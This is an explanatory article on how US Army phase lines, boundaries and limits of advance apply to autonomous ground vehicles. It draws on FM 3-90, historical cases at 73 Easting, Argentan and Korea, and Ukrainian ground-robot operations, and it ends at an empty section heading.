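# Phase lines, boundaries and limits of advance as limits on the movement of autonomous ground vehicles

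## What do phase lines, boundaries and limits of advance require of a unit?

Commanders regulate what subordinate units do and where through control measures, which are instructions usually drawn on a map. Three kinds of line matter most for movement on the ground. A phase line runs along a recognisable feature such as a river or a ridge, and units report when they cross it. A boundary separates one unit's area of responsibility from another's. A limit of advance marks how far an attacking unit may go. Soldiers learn these conventions early and apply them with a good deal of judgment, and armies now also have to apply them to uncrewed vehicles.

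An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no driver aboard. How much of the driving a human does remotely varies widely. In teleoperation, a human drives continuously over a radio, satellite or cable link while watching a video feed. That operator can look at the map and keep to the lines on it much as a driver in the cab would. With more autonomy, the operator sets a string of points and the vehicle's software steers between them, avoiding rocks and ditches. With the most autonomy, the operator gives only a destination and the software picks the route. The software needs to hold more of the map as the human does less of the steering. A single vehicle can shift between these modes in one trip, for instance from remote driving to self-steering when the radio link drops.

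*How The Army Fights*, a guide the US Army issued in October 2026, provides for autonomous ground vehicles to deliver supplies along routes that are dangerous for people, according to UA.News' *US Army issues new guide to modern warfare*. The March 2025 revision of FM 3-0, the Army's main operations manual, added an instruction to make first contact with the enemy using "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026). A commander who follows that instruction on the ground will often have robots ahead of the soldiers, and the robots will reach the lines first.

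### The definitions

The definitions below come from Appendix A of the U.S. Army's *FM 3-90 Tactics* (May 2023). That edition appears still to be current in October 2026, though the evidence is indirect. FM 3-90 is not among the new and revised manuals named in the U.S. Army's March 2026 account of its doctrine updates. *Not Just Arbitrary Lines* (Schoffer and Maness, 2025), by two officers of the 1st Armored Division, still cites the May 2023 text. *How The Army Fights* does not replace it either, because that guide covers the operational and strategic levels of war, meaning campaigns rather than single engagements (Military Times, *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, 2026). FM 3-90 takes its definition of a zone from FM 3-0, which the Army has since revised, so anyone writing rules for a vehicle should check that term against the newer text.

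The phase line is the least restrictive of the three. Paragraph A-33 defines it as an "easily identified feature" that serves the control and coordination of military operations. Commanders place phase lines on roads, railroad tracks, rivers and ridgelines where they can, because people on the ground can easily recognise these. A unit normally reports to headquarters when it crosses a phase line and keeps going. It halts only on a specific order, though a newcomer would probably take the line for a stop line. A phase line does not divide responsibility between units unless a commander designates it as a boundary or the operation order attaches duties to it.

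"Phase line" is also the general term for several stricter kinds of line, which can look much the same on the map apart from an abbreviation beside the name. The line of departure, often itself a phase line, coordinates the start of an attack so that the attacking elements strike the enemy in the intended order and at the right time. At the probable line of deployment, a unit spreads out into its assault formation. At a battle handover line, responsibility for the fight passes between a force holding the ground and a force moving through it. One line can serve more than one purpose. In the U.S. Army's illustration of an attack, Phase Line ROBERT is both the probable line of deployment and the line at which supporting fire lifts or shifts. What a vehicle should do at Phase Line ROBERT therefore depends on the label beside the name and anything the written order adds.

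A boundary is a stronger control than a phase line. Under paragraph A-16, it marks off areas of ground so that adjacent units can coordinate and keep out of each other's way. Paragraph A-17 distinguishes lateral boundaries, on the left and right of a unit's area, from the rear boundary behind it and the forward boundary, which is the farthest limit of its responsibility in the direction of the enemy. Commanders normally draw boundaries along terrain features, but they should not split responsibility for a road, river, railway or important piece of high ground. A boundary that follows a road should therefore leave the whole road to one unit. This matters to a vehicle because the road may be the only easy ground to drive on for a kilometre.

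A unit may manoeuvre inside its boundaries without close coordination with its neighbours, as long as it stays within the overall plan. The restriction on crossing a boundary follows from each unit's responsibility for its own ground; paragraph A-16 does not ban crossing outright. Schoffer and Maness list terrain management, movement control, clearance of fires and security among the duties of a unit that holds an area of operations, which is an area enclosed by boundaries. A unit that crosses a boundary enters ground where its neighbour controls movement and clears fires, so it first needs that neighbour's agreement or an order from the headquarters above them both.

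In paragraph A-61, a zone is the area that a headquarters gives to an attacking unit. It has rear and lateral boundaries but no front boundary. The open front lets the unit move faster and makes it easier to match its fire to the enemy ahead. The headquarters still needs to control forward movement, so it uses other measures, and the Army's first example is a limit of advance.

Paragraph A-53 defines the limit of advance as "a phase line used to control forward progress of the attack". Unlike an ordinary phase line, it is restrictive, so the attacking unit advances none of its "elements or assets" beyond it. Security forces, which a unit sends out to give early warning, may go up to the line but not past it. The unit may still shoot beyond it with direct fire (at targets the gunner can see) and indirect fire (such as mortars and artillery). Commanders usually choose a linear terrain feature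 far enough beyond the objective to give the unit room to defend what it has taken.

Forward boundaries and limits of advance both stop a unit from moving forward. A forward boundary is always a limit of advance, because the unit's attack must end where its responsibility ends. A limit of advance can also be set short of the forward boundary, so that the ground beyond it stays in the unit's area and the unit can keep firing there with little hindrance. The U.S. Army advises that the two should rarely coincide, because a forward boundary restricts supporting fire on its far side. A well-drawn plan therefore usually includes a belt of ground that the unit can fire into but may not enter.

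### Does the limit of advance bind a robot?

On its face, paragraph A-53 applies to UGVs. A UGV that belongs to a unit is one of that unit's assets on any ordinary reading, and the paragraph has no exception for vehicles without crews. Paragraph A-2 adds that control measures "apply to all forces". A robot sent ahead to look for the enemy does at most the work of a security force, and security forces also stop at the line.

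An autonomous vehicle should stop at the limit of advance unless the commander moves the line or grants an exception. One reason for the limit is to keep people from getting so far forward that the enemy can cut them off. This matters less for a machine, which can be cheap enough to lose, and a commander might willingly risk losing one to see what lies 200 m past the line. But the vehicle's software should not assume that permission, because the other reason for the limit applies even without a crew. Gunners firing in support of the attack expect nothing friendly beyond the line, so a vehicle moving there will look to them like an enemy vehicle. Soldiers may also go forward to recover it.

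The same literal reading would cover a small drone in the air, since it is also an asset. This probably causes little trouble in practice, because armies have separate airspace measures for aircraft. Appendix A has no separate lines for ground robots, so armies have to use the ordinary ones for them.

### Crossing, firing and changing the line

The table puts the rules side by side. It includes the line of departure because every attack in the later examples starts from one.

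| Line | On reaching it, the unit | May the unit cross? | May it fire across? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase line with no further label | reports and keeps moving, unless the order says to halt | Yes | Yes, as far as this line is concerned | The commander who set it |
| Line of departure | crosses at the ordered time | Yes, on time | Yes, within the fire plan | The commander who set it |
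| Lateral boundary | stays on its own side, or coordinates with the neighbour | Only with the neighbour's agreement or an order from above | Direct fire: yes, at clearly identified enemy, if it endangers no friendly forces. Indirect fire: after coordination | The headquarters above both units |
| Forward boundary | stops | Only if the higher headquarters moves the line or orders the crossing | As for a lateral boundary, coordinating with whoever is responsible for the ground beyond | The next higher headquarters |
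| Limit of advance | stops; security forces may go up to the line | No | Yes, direct and indirect | Whoever set it, typically a higher headquarters |

Some of these cells are inferred. For example, Appendix A does not state who may move a plain phase line, but it does state that commanders establish phase lines, which implies that a subordinate may not move a line a commander has set. Subordinates can add lines inside the ones they receive, and they must share these with the units above, below and beside them. They must also include every line from the higher headquarters in their own orders. A platoon can therefore be under stricter limits than its brigade drew, but never looser ones.

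The authority to set forward and rear boundaries is explicit. Schoffer and Maness explain that the corps sets the division's forward boundary and the division sets the brigade's. They also describe the difficulty this caused the 1st Armored Division in Warfighter Exercise 25-1, a large command-post exercise. The corps moved the division's forward boundary out faster than the division could prepare the ground behind it, and the division had to ask for changes. The area behind its brigades also kept growing as they advanced. The division could not give up any of this area on its own because the corps also set the rear boundary, and the corps was short of troops to secure more ground itself.

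The same exercise shows that staffs draw these lines on assumptions. The planners expected to meet the enemy fairly deep in their area, but the enemy reached the first river crossing before them, and the plan, including its boundaries, was too inflexible to cope. Schoffer and Maness attribute a 48-hour delay and considerable losses to this. They recommend that staffs tie each boundary shift to stated conditions agreed during planning.

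### Lines for movement and lines for fire

A tactical map also has lines that regulate firing but do not directly limit where a vehicle may drive. The U.S. Army calls them fire support coordination measures. Some are permissive, which makes it easier to attack targets, and others are restrictive. Artillery and other surface-to-surface weapons may fire beyond a coordinated fire line at any time without further coordination on the ground, as long as the target lies within the boundaries of the headquarters that set the line. A fire support coordination line serves a related purpose for a larger force and also applies to aircraft. The Army states that it is not a boundary. Any weapon system may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that established it.

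Even experienced staffs can confuse the two families. At the National Training Center in January 2024, the 1st Armored Division used the coordinated fire line to separate the area where the division directed the fight from the areas where its brigades did. According to Schoffer and Maness, the staff later recognised that a coordinated fire line speeds up attacks on targets but does not settle who is responsible for attacking them. Within a few months, the division had switched to areas of operations and replaced the fire line with a brigade forward boundary.

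A line's name can be misleading. A final coordination line, for example, is a phase line just short of the enemy. Commanders use it to time when the supporting guns stop firing or switch targets as the assault troops close in. The Army states that it is not a fire support coordination measure, although its name sounds like one. Software that classified lines on a map by the words in their names would misclassify it.

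Fire lines still matter to a moving vehicle in one indirect way. A headquarters might naturally place a coordinated fire line at or just past the limit of advance. If it does, a robot that overruns the limit drives into ground where friendly artillery can fire without further clearance from the ground commander, so nobody has to make the call that might have saved the robot. The gunners must still comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war.

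### What the lines are for

Commanders draw movement lines for several reasons, and the harm a breach does depends on the reason. One reason is to coordinate units' movement. Units start in order at the line of departure, and the commander tracks their progress from their reports at phase lines. If the left-hand company has crossed the river and the right-hand one is a kilometre short of it, the commander can hold the left back before it exposes its flank. Units travel at different speeds over different ground, and the U.S. Army wants commanders to allow for this when they choose a line of departure. A slow robot in the column adds another speed to allow for. A vehicle that crosses a phase line without reporting does no physical harm, but it leaves the commander wrong about how far it has got.

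Another purpose, served mainly by boundaries, is to stop friendly units from colliding with or shooting each other. A unit that knows where its neighbours are can fire within its own area with some confidence, so a friendly unit that enters unannounced risks being shot. Infiltration lanes, corridors along which troops slip forward past the enemy, work similarly. According to Appendix A, a lane's left and right limits act as lateral boundaries, and units that leave it risk being hit by friendly fire.

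The limit of advance also has its own purpose: it is meant to prevent overextension. An attacking force that has just won its objective is tempted to keep going, past its supplies and artillery, and some have suffered badly as a result. Because the line rules out chasing a beaten enemy, the Army tells commanders to use it only when they do not want to exploit the success or launch a pursuit.

Every line takes some freedom from the people who have to obey it, so the Army advises using as few as possible. Paragraph A-43 asks for the minimum that the mission requires, so that subordinates can respond when the situation changes. The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-90 Offense and Defense* (2019), the shorter publication from which FM 3-90 takes its definition of a limit of advance, uses the phrase "minimum-essential control measures". It also places the choice and arrangement of control measures under the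 art of tactics, alongside the level of risk and the tempo of the operation, which means the Army expects the commander who draws the lines to use judgment. Using few lines also requires more judgment from whoever moves between them, and a self-steering vehicle has much less of it than a platoon leader.

Allies use different terms for some of these lines. British orders commonly use "limit of exploitation" where American orders use "limit of advance". NATO terminology includes a "report line", a name that makes explicit the reporting normally required at an American phase line. In a multinational force, it is safer to program a vehicle with the rule for each line than to rely on the line's name.

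### An example map

The rest of this discussion uses one invented map, in which a unit attacks northward in a zone 2,000 m wide. Distances forward are measured from the line of departure, and distances across the zone are measured from the western boundary.

| Feature | Position | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Western boundary | 0 m across | Stay east of it |
| Eastern boundary | 2,000 m across | Stay west of it; a friendly unit is on the other side |
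| Line of departure | 0 m forward | Cross at the ordered time |
| Phase Line RED | 1,500 m forward | Report and continue |
| Objective | 2,400 to 2,700 m forward | Seize and defend |
| Limit of advance BLUE | 3,000 m forward | Do not pass; fire beyond it is allowed |

Suppose one of the unit's UGVs follows the leading troops north. It waits behind the line of departure until the ordered time. At 1,500 m it transmits a report that it has crossed RED and keeps moving. If the order had been "halt on RED", it would stop there until someone released it, although the line would look the same on the map. After another 900 m it reaches the near edge of the objective. It can move another 300 m beyond the far edge, the space the commander has left for defending the objective, and it stops at BLUE.

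The zone extends past BLUE and has no forward boundary, so the unit's machine guns and mortars can engage the enemy at 3,400 m while all its vehicles stay short of 3,000 m.

If an enemy vehicle appears 150 m beyond the eastern boundary, the unit's gunners may fire at it directly once they have clearly identified it, provided the shot does not endanger the neighbouring unit. The unit may fire its mortars at the vehicle only after coordinating with that neighbour. The UGV may not cross the boundary to investigate unless the neighbour agrees or the headquarters above both units orders it, even if the way across is an open field and the neighbour's nearest soldier is a kilometre away.

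## What do human commanders do when they cannot keep to a line?

The UGV on the invented map stops at BLUE because stopping there is not dangerous. Commanders in real battles have had strong reasons to cross a line, and they have not all made the same choice. In Iraq in 1991, a captain drove past his limit of advance in the middle of a tank battle. In Normandy in 1944, a general held his troops at a boundary while the last escape route for two German armies lay open on the other side. In Korea in 1950, General Douglas MacArthur removed a line near the Chinese border, against the policy of his superiors in Washington.

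### 73 Easting, February 1991

The Second Armored Cavalry Regiment was moving through the Iraqi desert ahead of the US VII Corps to find the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, so that the heavy divisions behind it could attack them. The desert had few rivers or ridges for a line to follow, so the Americans used eastings, the north-south grid lines on a military map, here spaced a kilometre apart. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, first set the regiment's limit of advance at the 60 Easting, according to *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, an essay in The Strategy Bridge. H.R. McMaster, who commanded one of the regiment's troops there, wrote the essay 25 years later. Franks planned to pass a fresh division through the regiment that evening, but bad weather delayed the division, so he moved the limit 10 km east to the 70 Easting.

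McMaster, then a captain, commanded about 140 soldiers, nine tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles in Eagle Troop. In *Battle of 73 Easting*, which he drafted right after the ceasefire, he writes that the order to attack as far as the 70 Easting came at 3:25 p.m. on 26 February. But in the *Transcript of Taped Interview with Officers of E Trp 2/2 ACR*, recorded five days after the battle, he tells a Major Sandridge that the limit moved in steps, from the 62 Easting to the 67 and then to the 70, and complains about the "lurching" this caused. Both accounts have the limit at 70 by the time of the main fight.

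He had no detailed intelligence, and a sandstorm had cut visibility. When one of his lieutenants asked what kind of contact to expect, he could only answer "enemy contact". At 4:18 p.m. his tank came over a slight rise and he saw eight dug-in Iraqi tanks close ahead. The first one his gunner hit was 1,420 m away. Four minutes later the troop was level with the first Iraqi line, and every tank directly in front of it was burning. The defence along the 70 Easting turned out to have 30 tanks, 14 armoured personnel carriers and several hundred infantry.

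Around this time Lieutenant John Gifford, the troop's second-in-command, called from the command post to remind McMaster that the 70 Easting was the limit of advance. The troop had already crossed it. "I can't stop," McMaster told him. "We're still in contact. Tell them I'm sorry." Gifford explained the situation to squadron headquarters, the next level up. The squadron's operations officer, Major Douglas MacGregor, was driving with the tanks and could see the situation himself.

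McMaster reasoned that a halt would lose the shock of those first minutes and give Iraqi units farther east time to organise while his own tanks sat still in front of them. There were more Iraqis ahead, including a reserve of 17 tanks about 2 km farther on. The troop drove into that position as well and stopped at 4:40 p.m. just short of the 74 Easting, nearly 4 km past its limit. McMaster had lost nobody when he chose to stop there, on a low ridge with a view of several kilometres and an apparent gap in the defence beyond it.

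He overrode only one line that day, because as far as he could tell, obeying it would have got his soldiers killed. When the assault brought the troop to its southern limit, with a neighbouring squadron on the other side, he steered northeast to stay inside it. Two nights earlier he had let some fleeing Iraqi infantry go, partly because chasing them would have taken the troop well outside the squadron's zone. He also cancelled an artillery mission in front of his own tanks because they were advancing so fast that they might have run into the shells.

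The crossing created risks, although none led to disaster. The neighbouring squadron did not know that Eagle Troop had met the enemy, and it had halted its nearest unit, Iron Troop. When McMaster stopped, Iron was more than 5 km behind him and his southern flank was open. His officers had to talk to Iron on its radio net so that it would not mistake them for Iraqis, and one of them told the troop which directions not to fire in. There was also a gap to the north, where the scouts McMaster sent to close it ran into three Iraqi tanks at close range and destroyed them with missiles.

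Eagle Troop was also now on the line beyond which artillery and aircraft could strike without further clearance. When a captured Iraqi major asked for a party to go about a kilometre east and bring in his wounded, McMaster refused because it was too dangerous. He had good reason to worry about friendly fire. Earlier that afternoon, when the troop was just past the 62 Easting, American sensors had shown its vehicles as a moving enemy force, and a rocket strike on them was in preparation. McMaster radioed to stop it, but the fire support staffs at squadron and regiment had already done so because the troop had kept reporting how far forward it was.

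McMaster was probably right to keep going, but nearly all the evidence comes from him and his officers, who won the battle. A less one-sided battle might have left a small unit stranded 4 km out with both flanks open. Franks had also told the regiment around midday not to become decisively engaged, meaning not to get into a fight it could not break off, and an assault straight through a dug-in tank force looks much like such a fight. In his 1991 account, McMaster gives no reason for the limit at 70. If he did not know that it had to do with another division coming through, he could not have weighed how crossing it would affect that division. The division ended up passing south of him that night and continued the attack.

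### Argentan, August 1944

In Normandy the line was a boundary, and the commander stayed behind it. A failed German counterattack on 7 August 1944 had left most of two German armies, more than 100,000 men, exposed to Allied forces closing in from several sides. The First Canadian Army was attacking south towards the town of Falaise, and the US XV Corps, part of General George Patton's Third Army, was advancing north towards Argentan. If the two met, they would surround the Germans.

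General Omar Bradley commanded the American army group. General Bernard Montgomery commanded the British and Canadian one and, until September, all the Allied ground forces, so only he could move the boundary between them. Montgomery set it just south of Argentan. He thought the Canadians would reach the town first, because they had less far to go and he expected the Germans to concentrate against the Americans. But the Canadians stalled 8 miles (13 km) short of Falaise, and the American XV Corps moved fast. By 13 August the corps was slightly over the boundary, and Patton had told it to push on slowly towards Falaise. That afternoon, with less than 25 miles (40 km) between the Americans and the Canadians, Bradley ordered the corps to halt.

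*General Bradley's Decision at Argentan (13 August 1944)*, by the US Army historian Martin Blumenson, is the fullest early study of Bradley's decision to halt, and it sets out the reasons Bradley gave in his memoirs. Bradley wrote that he had no authority to go farther because the ground ahead belonged to Montgomery. He thought a head-on meeting with the Canadians would be a "dangerous and uncontrollable maneuver", since the two friendly armies might start shelling each other. He also preferred "a solid shoulder at Argentan to a broken neck at Falaise". He believed that 19 German divisions were already rushing for the gap and would overrun a thin line of Americans across it.

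Not all of this is accurate. On 13 August Hitler still wanted another attack, and his commanders only began to organise a withdrawal through the gap on the afternoon of 16 August, so the Germans were not yet rushing to escape. Bradley later said the meeting with the Canadians could have been made safer by agreeing on a landmark as the meeting point or by shifting one army's line of advance a few miles to the side. He was right about authority, but he had not asked to cross the boundary and Montgomery had not forbidden it.

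Although Bradley overestimated one threat, his decision to halt was defensible because it protected XV Corps from another that he apparently did not know about. The corps had a wide gap on its left, and the Germans were preparing a large attack that would have come through it. Blumenson thinks this alone would seem to justify the halt.

Many senior officers thought it was a mistake. Patton was furious at the time. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, wrote afterwards that closing the gap might have produced "a complete battle of annihilation", though he was in France that week and did not intervene. Bradley also came to see the failure to close the gap as a mistake and blamed Montgomery. Montgomery's own chief of staff thought the Allies might have closed the gap if the boundary had not held the Americans back. The Australian war correspondent Chester Wilmot put more of the blame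 on the northern attack, which he thought lacked speed and strength.

Blumenson sides with Bradley. Between 20,000 and 40,000 Germans escaped, but they left almost all their heavy equipment behind, and the Allies counted 50,000 prisoners and 10,000 dead in the area. Blumenson's only real criticism is that Bradley might have let XV Corps take Argentan first. He may have become harsher with age, since his 1993 book on the battle is subtitled "the campaign that should have won World War II", as listed in Citizendium's *Omar Bradley/Bibliography*. A US officer's paper, *Falaise-Argentan Gap*, blames a lack of unity of effort under Eisenhower.

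Bradley never called Montgomery to propose crossing the boundary between their army groups. *The Argentan-Falaise Pocket*, the chapter on these events in Blumenson's longer campaign history, lists the unmoved boundary first among five likely reasons for the halt. Blumenson attributes Bradley's silence to good manners and the subtleties of coalition warfare. Proposing a crossing to an army group commander of another nation was in effect recommending it. Montgomery would probably have felt obliged to agree, and he would then have been responsible for a risky move that Bradley himself did not fully believe in.

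That may well be how it felt, but the silence helped delay the closing of the pocket. Montgomery had based the boundary on a forecast about the Canadians, and by 13 August the forecast had proved wrong. On 14 August, after waiting a day for an invitation, Bradley sent part of XV Corps east towards the Seine without consulting Montgomery, believing that many of the Germans had already escaped. When Montgomery proposed on 16 August that the two armies meet northeast of Argentan, the Americans no longer had enough troops in place to do it quickly. They met the Canadians on 19 August and closed the pocket securely the next day. Asking was clearly possible, because another American corps, VII Corps, asked to cross the boundary that same week and Montgomery agreed.

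Two incidents near Argentan show what can happen at lower levels of command when units ignore their assigned routes or keep to routes that no longer make sense. In the first, on 12 August, XV Corps told a French armoured division to pass west of a large forest and an American one to pass east of it. The French commander split his division into three columns, sending one along each side of the forest and one through the middle. His right-hand column took a road reserved for the Americans and blocked them for six hours. Blumenson writes that in that time the German commander put together the defence that stopped the next American attack.

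The next day an American infantry regiment, the 318th, did the opposite. It had orders to advance quickly without regard to the units on either side, and staff officers had left out an instruction from Third Army to halt on meeting XV Corps. When it ran into another American division on the same roads, it refused to move because it was certain it was on the right road, as it was according to its orders. It did not know that its headquarters had already dropped the mission. The argument went on until the regimental commander reached his division by radio and learned that he should stop.

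### Korea, October 1950

The line in Korea limited how close non-Korean ground troops could go to the Soviet and Chinese borders, and had little to do with keeping friendly units apart. On 27 September 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, told MacArthur that "as a matter of policy" he should use no non-Korean ground troops in the province next to the Soviet Union or along the border with Manchuria, in China. By October, the United Nations forces under his command were driving north through North Korea, and the enemy army was collapsing.

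According to *Signs of Victory*, Korean War Online's copy of a chapter from the US Army's official history, MacArthur allowed only South Korean troops to operate north of a line across the peninsula. On 17 October he moved the line a long way north, to within 40 miles (65 km) of Manchuria at its closest. On 24 October he removed the restriction and told his two field commanders, Generals Walton Walker and Edward Almond, to drive forward as fast as they could with all their forces. He reminded them that the restriction had existed only because the enemy might surrender.

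On that explanation, lifting the restriction made sense. Korean War Online's *The Invasion of North Korea* recounts that MacArthur broadcast a demand for surrender on 1 October and the North Koreans never answered. Walker and Almond could see that the enemy army was beaten and winter was coming. But the Joint Chiefs had not given MacArthur that reason. Their instruction limited the nationality of the troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders, rather than their number, so its likeliest purpose was to avoid provoking those two countries. An American officer could not have told from what he saw at the front whether that purpose still held.

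The Joint Chiefs wrote to MacArthur the same day, saying that the order caused them some concern and asking for his reasons. He replied that the South Koreans were too weak and too short of good leaders to take the border areas alone. He also pointed out that the instruction of 27 September was open to change and was stated as policy rather than as a ban, and that the Secretary of Defense had since told him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically". He claimed that his meeting with President Truman on Wake Island had covered the whole subject, though nobody else there recorded any mention of it. The Joint Chiefs let the order stand. One of them, General J. Lawton Collins, later cited it to Congress as an example of MacArthur violating his orders.

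Lifting the line probably did not cause the long retreat that came later. South Korean reconnaissance troops, whom the line had never held back, reached the border town of Ch'osan on 26 October, according to ARSOF History's *The Korean War*. Two days later MacArthur's intelligence chief reported that his side had captured Chinese soldiers and that he believed organised Chinese units were in Korea. In the report, which Korean War Online quotes, he still thought the time for China to intervene had "long since passed". Chinese troops already fighting in Korea by then can hardly have gone in because of an order issued on 24 October. Walker's army attacked again on 24 November. Strong Chinese forces hit it after dark the next day, as Korean War Online's *Facing New Dilemmas* describes, and the retreat followed.

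The line MacArthur lifted was also a chance to stop and ask whether China would fight. The people who might have asked were in Washington, and he told them he had lifted it only because they wrote to him, when his troops were already moving.

### Why the line is there, and who knows

McMaster could judge most of what mattered about his limit from the hatch of his tank. He could see that stopping in the open was more dangerous than getting too far ahead. The boundary at Argentan was harder for XV Corps to judge, because the safety of crossing it depended on where the Canadians were and where their guns were aimed, and the corps could not see either. No one at the front in Korea could judge whether it was safe to cross the line there, because that depended on decisions made in Beijing and Moscow.

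Crossing a line to finish off a weakened enemy can therefore be right in one place and reckless in another, and the unit at the line may not have the facts to tell which. It may also have been given the wrong reason for the line. The explanation Walker and Almond received for theirs did not match Washington's policy.

The commanders also had different amounts of time to decide. McMaster had seconds, and any pause would have helped the Iraqis. Bradley had a telephone and at least a day, and MacArthur could exchange messages with Washington within a day or so. A commander who can ask before crossing has a much weaker excuse for not asking. McMaster did not wait for permission, but while he was still moving the squadron learned that he was past the line, and it could have ordered him back.

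### Disciplined initiative and commander's intent

US Army doctrine tries to deal with this by giving subordinates the commander's intent as well as a set of lines. Under ADP 6-0 (2019), the Army's publication on mission command, every order should include this short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Subordinates follow the plan while it fits the situation. When it no longer does, they have a duty to act in whatever way best serves the intent and to report what they are doing as soon as they can. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. Before departing from the plan, a subordinate should consider whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

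McMaster's crossing comes close to a textbook example of disciplined initiative. His regiment was there to find the Republican Guard and beat what it could, and he was doing that. The regiment's commander, Colonel Don Holder, had prepared his officers for such moments. The Strategy Bridge quotes him telling them in training, "Important decisions have to be made quickly by junior leaders in contact." The French column at Argentan also departed from its orders, but it gained little and delayed its neighbour by six hours. The two cases differ in discipline, and judging that takes a person who understands the whole operation. Whether a machine could do so is a question for policy and law.

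Initiative is the exception, though. Usually, whoever set a line moves it when it no longer fits. Franks moved his limit within a day when the weather changed, and MacArthur moved his line before he dropped it. A unit that finds a line in its way can ask for a change, as VII Corps did in Normandy and the 1st Armored Division did in its exercise. The change then has to reach everyone it affects. The 318th Infantry caused its traffic jam by obeying orders that its superiors had already abandoned. It did not know this, so more discipline at the roadside would not have helped.

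What a commander should do at a line depends a lot on why it is there. On the example map, suppose a company has taken the objective and reaches BLUE while fighting enemy tanks 300 m beyond it. Its commander should first consider whether he can win the fight by firing across the line from where he is. He may be unable to, because his vehicles are in the open and the enemy has found the range. In that case, if BLUE is there only to keep him from outrunning his supplies, he can reasonably push on to the next cover and report it on the way. But if the brigade's artillery is about to fire on everything north of BLUE, crossing could kill more of his soldiers than the tanks would. He cannot see those guns from the objective, so he needs to have been told about them beforehand or to get an answer on the radio. Without either, he is safer pulling back towards the objective.

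## How are ground robots kept within their assigned areas today?

Ukraine's ground robots now make about a thousand recorded trips a day, and in most cases a human operator keeps them within their assigned areas by steering them remotely. The vehicle therefore does not need to store the lines on the map. The operator can still use the kind of judgment McMaster used at the 70 Easting, but may be 10 km away from the vehicle.

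### How many trips, and what kind

The official count of UGV missions comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's software for tracking the situation at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives 19,940 missions for July 2026 and 25,143 for August, up from 7,511 in January. The ministry has made small revisions to these figures more than once. Its August release, *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), gives 19,969 for July. The series it published in November gives 19,935 for July, 25,136 for August and 31,398 for October, according to Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026).

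The ministry describes all of these as logistics and evacuation missions. The vast majority are simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), with a typical load of 200 to 300 kg. Evacuations are probably a small part of the total, since UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that robots carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations.

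Combat missions are much rarer than supply and evacuation missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports dozens of assaults with armed UGVs, though a single assault can involve many vehicles. Ukrainian troops used 28 near Lyman, according to 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy cited more than 20,000 "combat missions" in the first three months of 2026, but the ministry recorded 24,543 supply and evacuation missions in those months, so he was probably counting the same trips.

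A supply run goes between friendly positions, so it mostly crosses ground the unit already holds and has little reason to approach a limit of advance. It may well cross a lateral boundary, however. In Радіо Свобода's *«Втрачаємо дрони, а не людей»*, the commander of the 93rd Brigade's UGV battalion, call sign Elektryk, says that every unit for kilometres around has asked his crews to carry something in or out. A neighbour that asks for a delivery has in effect agreed to the crossing, as the boundary rule requires, but someone still has to warn its soldiers and drone pilots that the robot is coming.

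A few robots are sent much farther than any crew would go. In autumn 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion sent a UGV into enemy-held territory to fetch a soldier 33 days after he was wounded. Verkkouutiset's *Hurja evakuointi robotilla, ajoi 64 kilometriä taisteluiden keskellä* (2025) reports that six earlier attempts had failed and six robots had been lost. The seventh robot hit a mine on the way in, which damaged a wheel, but it brought the soldier back alive after driving 64 km, including 37 km on the damaged wheel. A commander can waive the limit of advance before a robot sets off on a trip like this.

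### What the operator has to do

Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes a September 2026 visit to NC13, a UGV company in the 3rd Army Corps. The company's operators sat in a command centre in the Kharkiv region with hand controllers and a black-and-white feed from the battlefield, and coordinated by talking over the messaging platform Discord. Another operator, a soldier with the call sign Akim, directs supply missions from a basement near Kostyantynivka, less than 10 km from the front, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*.

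Ukraine's procurement rules are written for UGVs with a human operator. In August 2026 its defence procurement agency opened its first tender for UGVs built to the ministry's own specifications. According to Delo.ua's *Роботи замість людей* (2026), the vehicles must cross rough ground, support remote control, and send the operator video and data on the vehicle's condition. These features let the operator keep a vehicle inside its area, but they do not confine it automatically.

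An operator watching the robot's video can see a river or a road and stop short of it, but a boundary across an open field looks like the rest of the field. To keep to that boundary, the operator needs the robot's position on a map, or a colleague who is watching from an aerial drone and can say when to turn. Both methods work only if the position is right and the operator has the current version of the boundary.

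Keeping a vehicle within its area also depends on the operator staying attentive for hours. One unit drove a single Termit, a Ukrainian tracked UGV, for 88.5 hours over 18 sorties in a month, or nearly five hours per sortie, a soldier says in the Lowy Institute's *ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The 2nd Corps of the National Guard describes the work as many hours of concentration in which any mistake can be fatal, in Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. If a tired operator lets the vehicle drift 100 m over a boundary, nothing in the tender requirements that Delo.ua lists would stop it. Trained operators are also a "systemic need", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026), and the military has contracted more than 22,000 new UGVs this year.

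This arrangement works only while the operator has a link to the vehicle. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that Starlink terminals have given Ukrainian operators far longer reliable contact with their UGVs than ordinary radio, which is easy to jam, but that Russia is working with China on ways to block Starlink. If the link fails and the vehicle has no instructions of its own, it can at best stand still, visible to enemy drones.

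### The robot that held a position for 45 days

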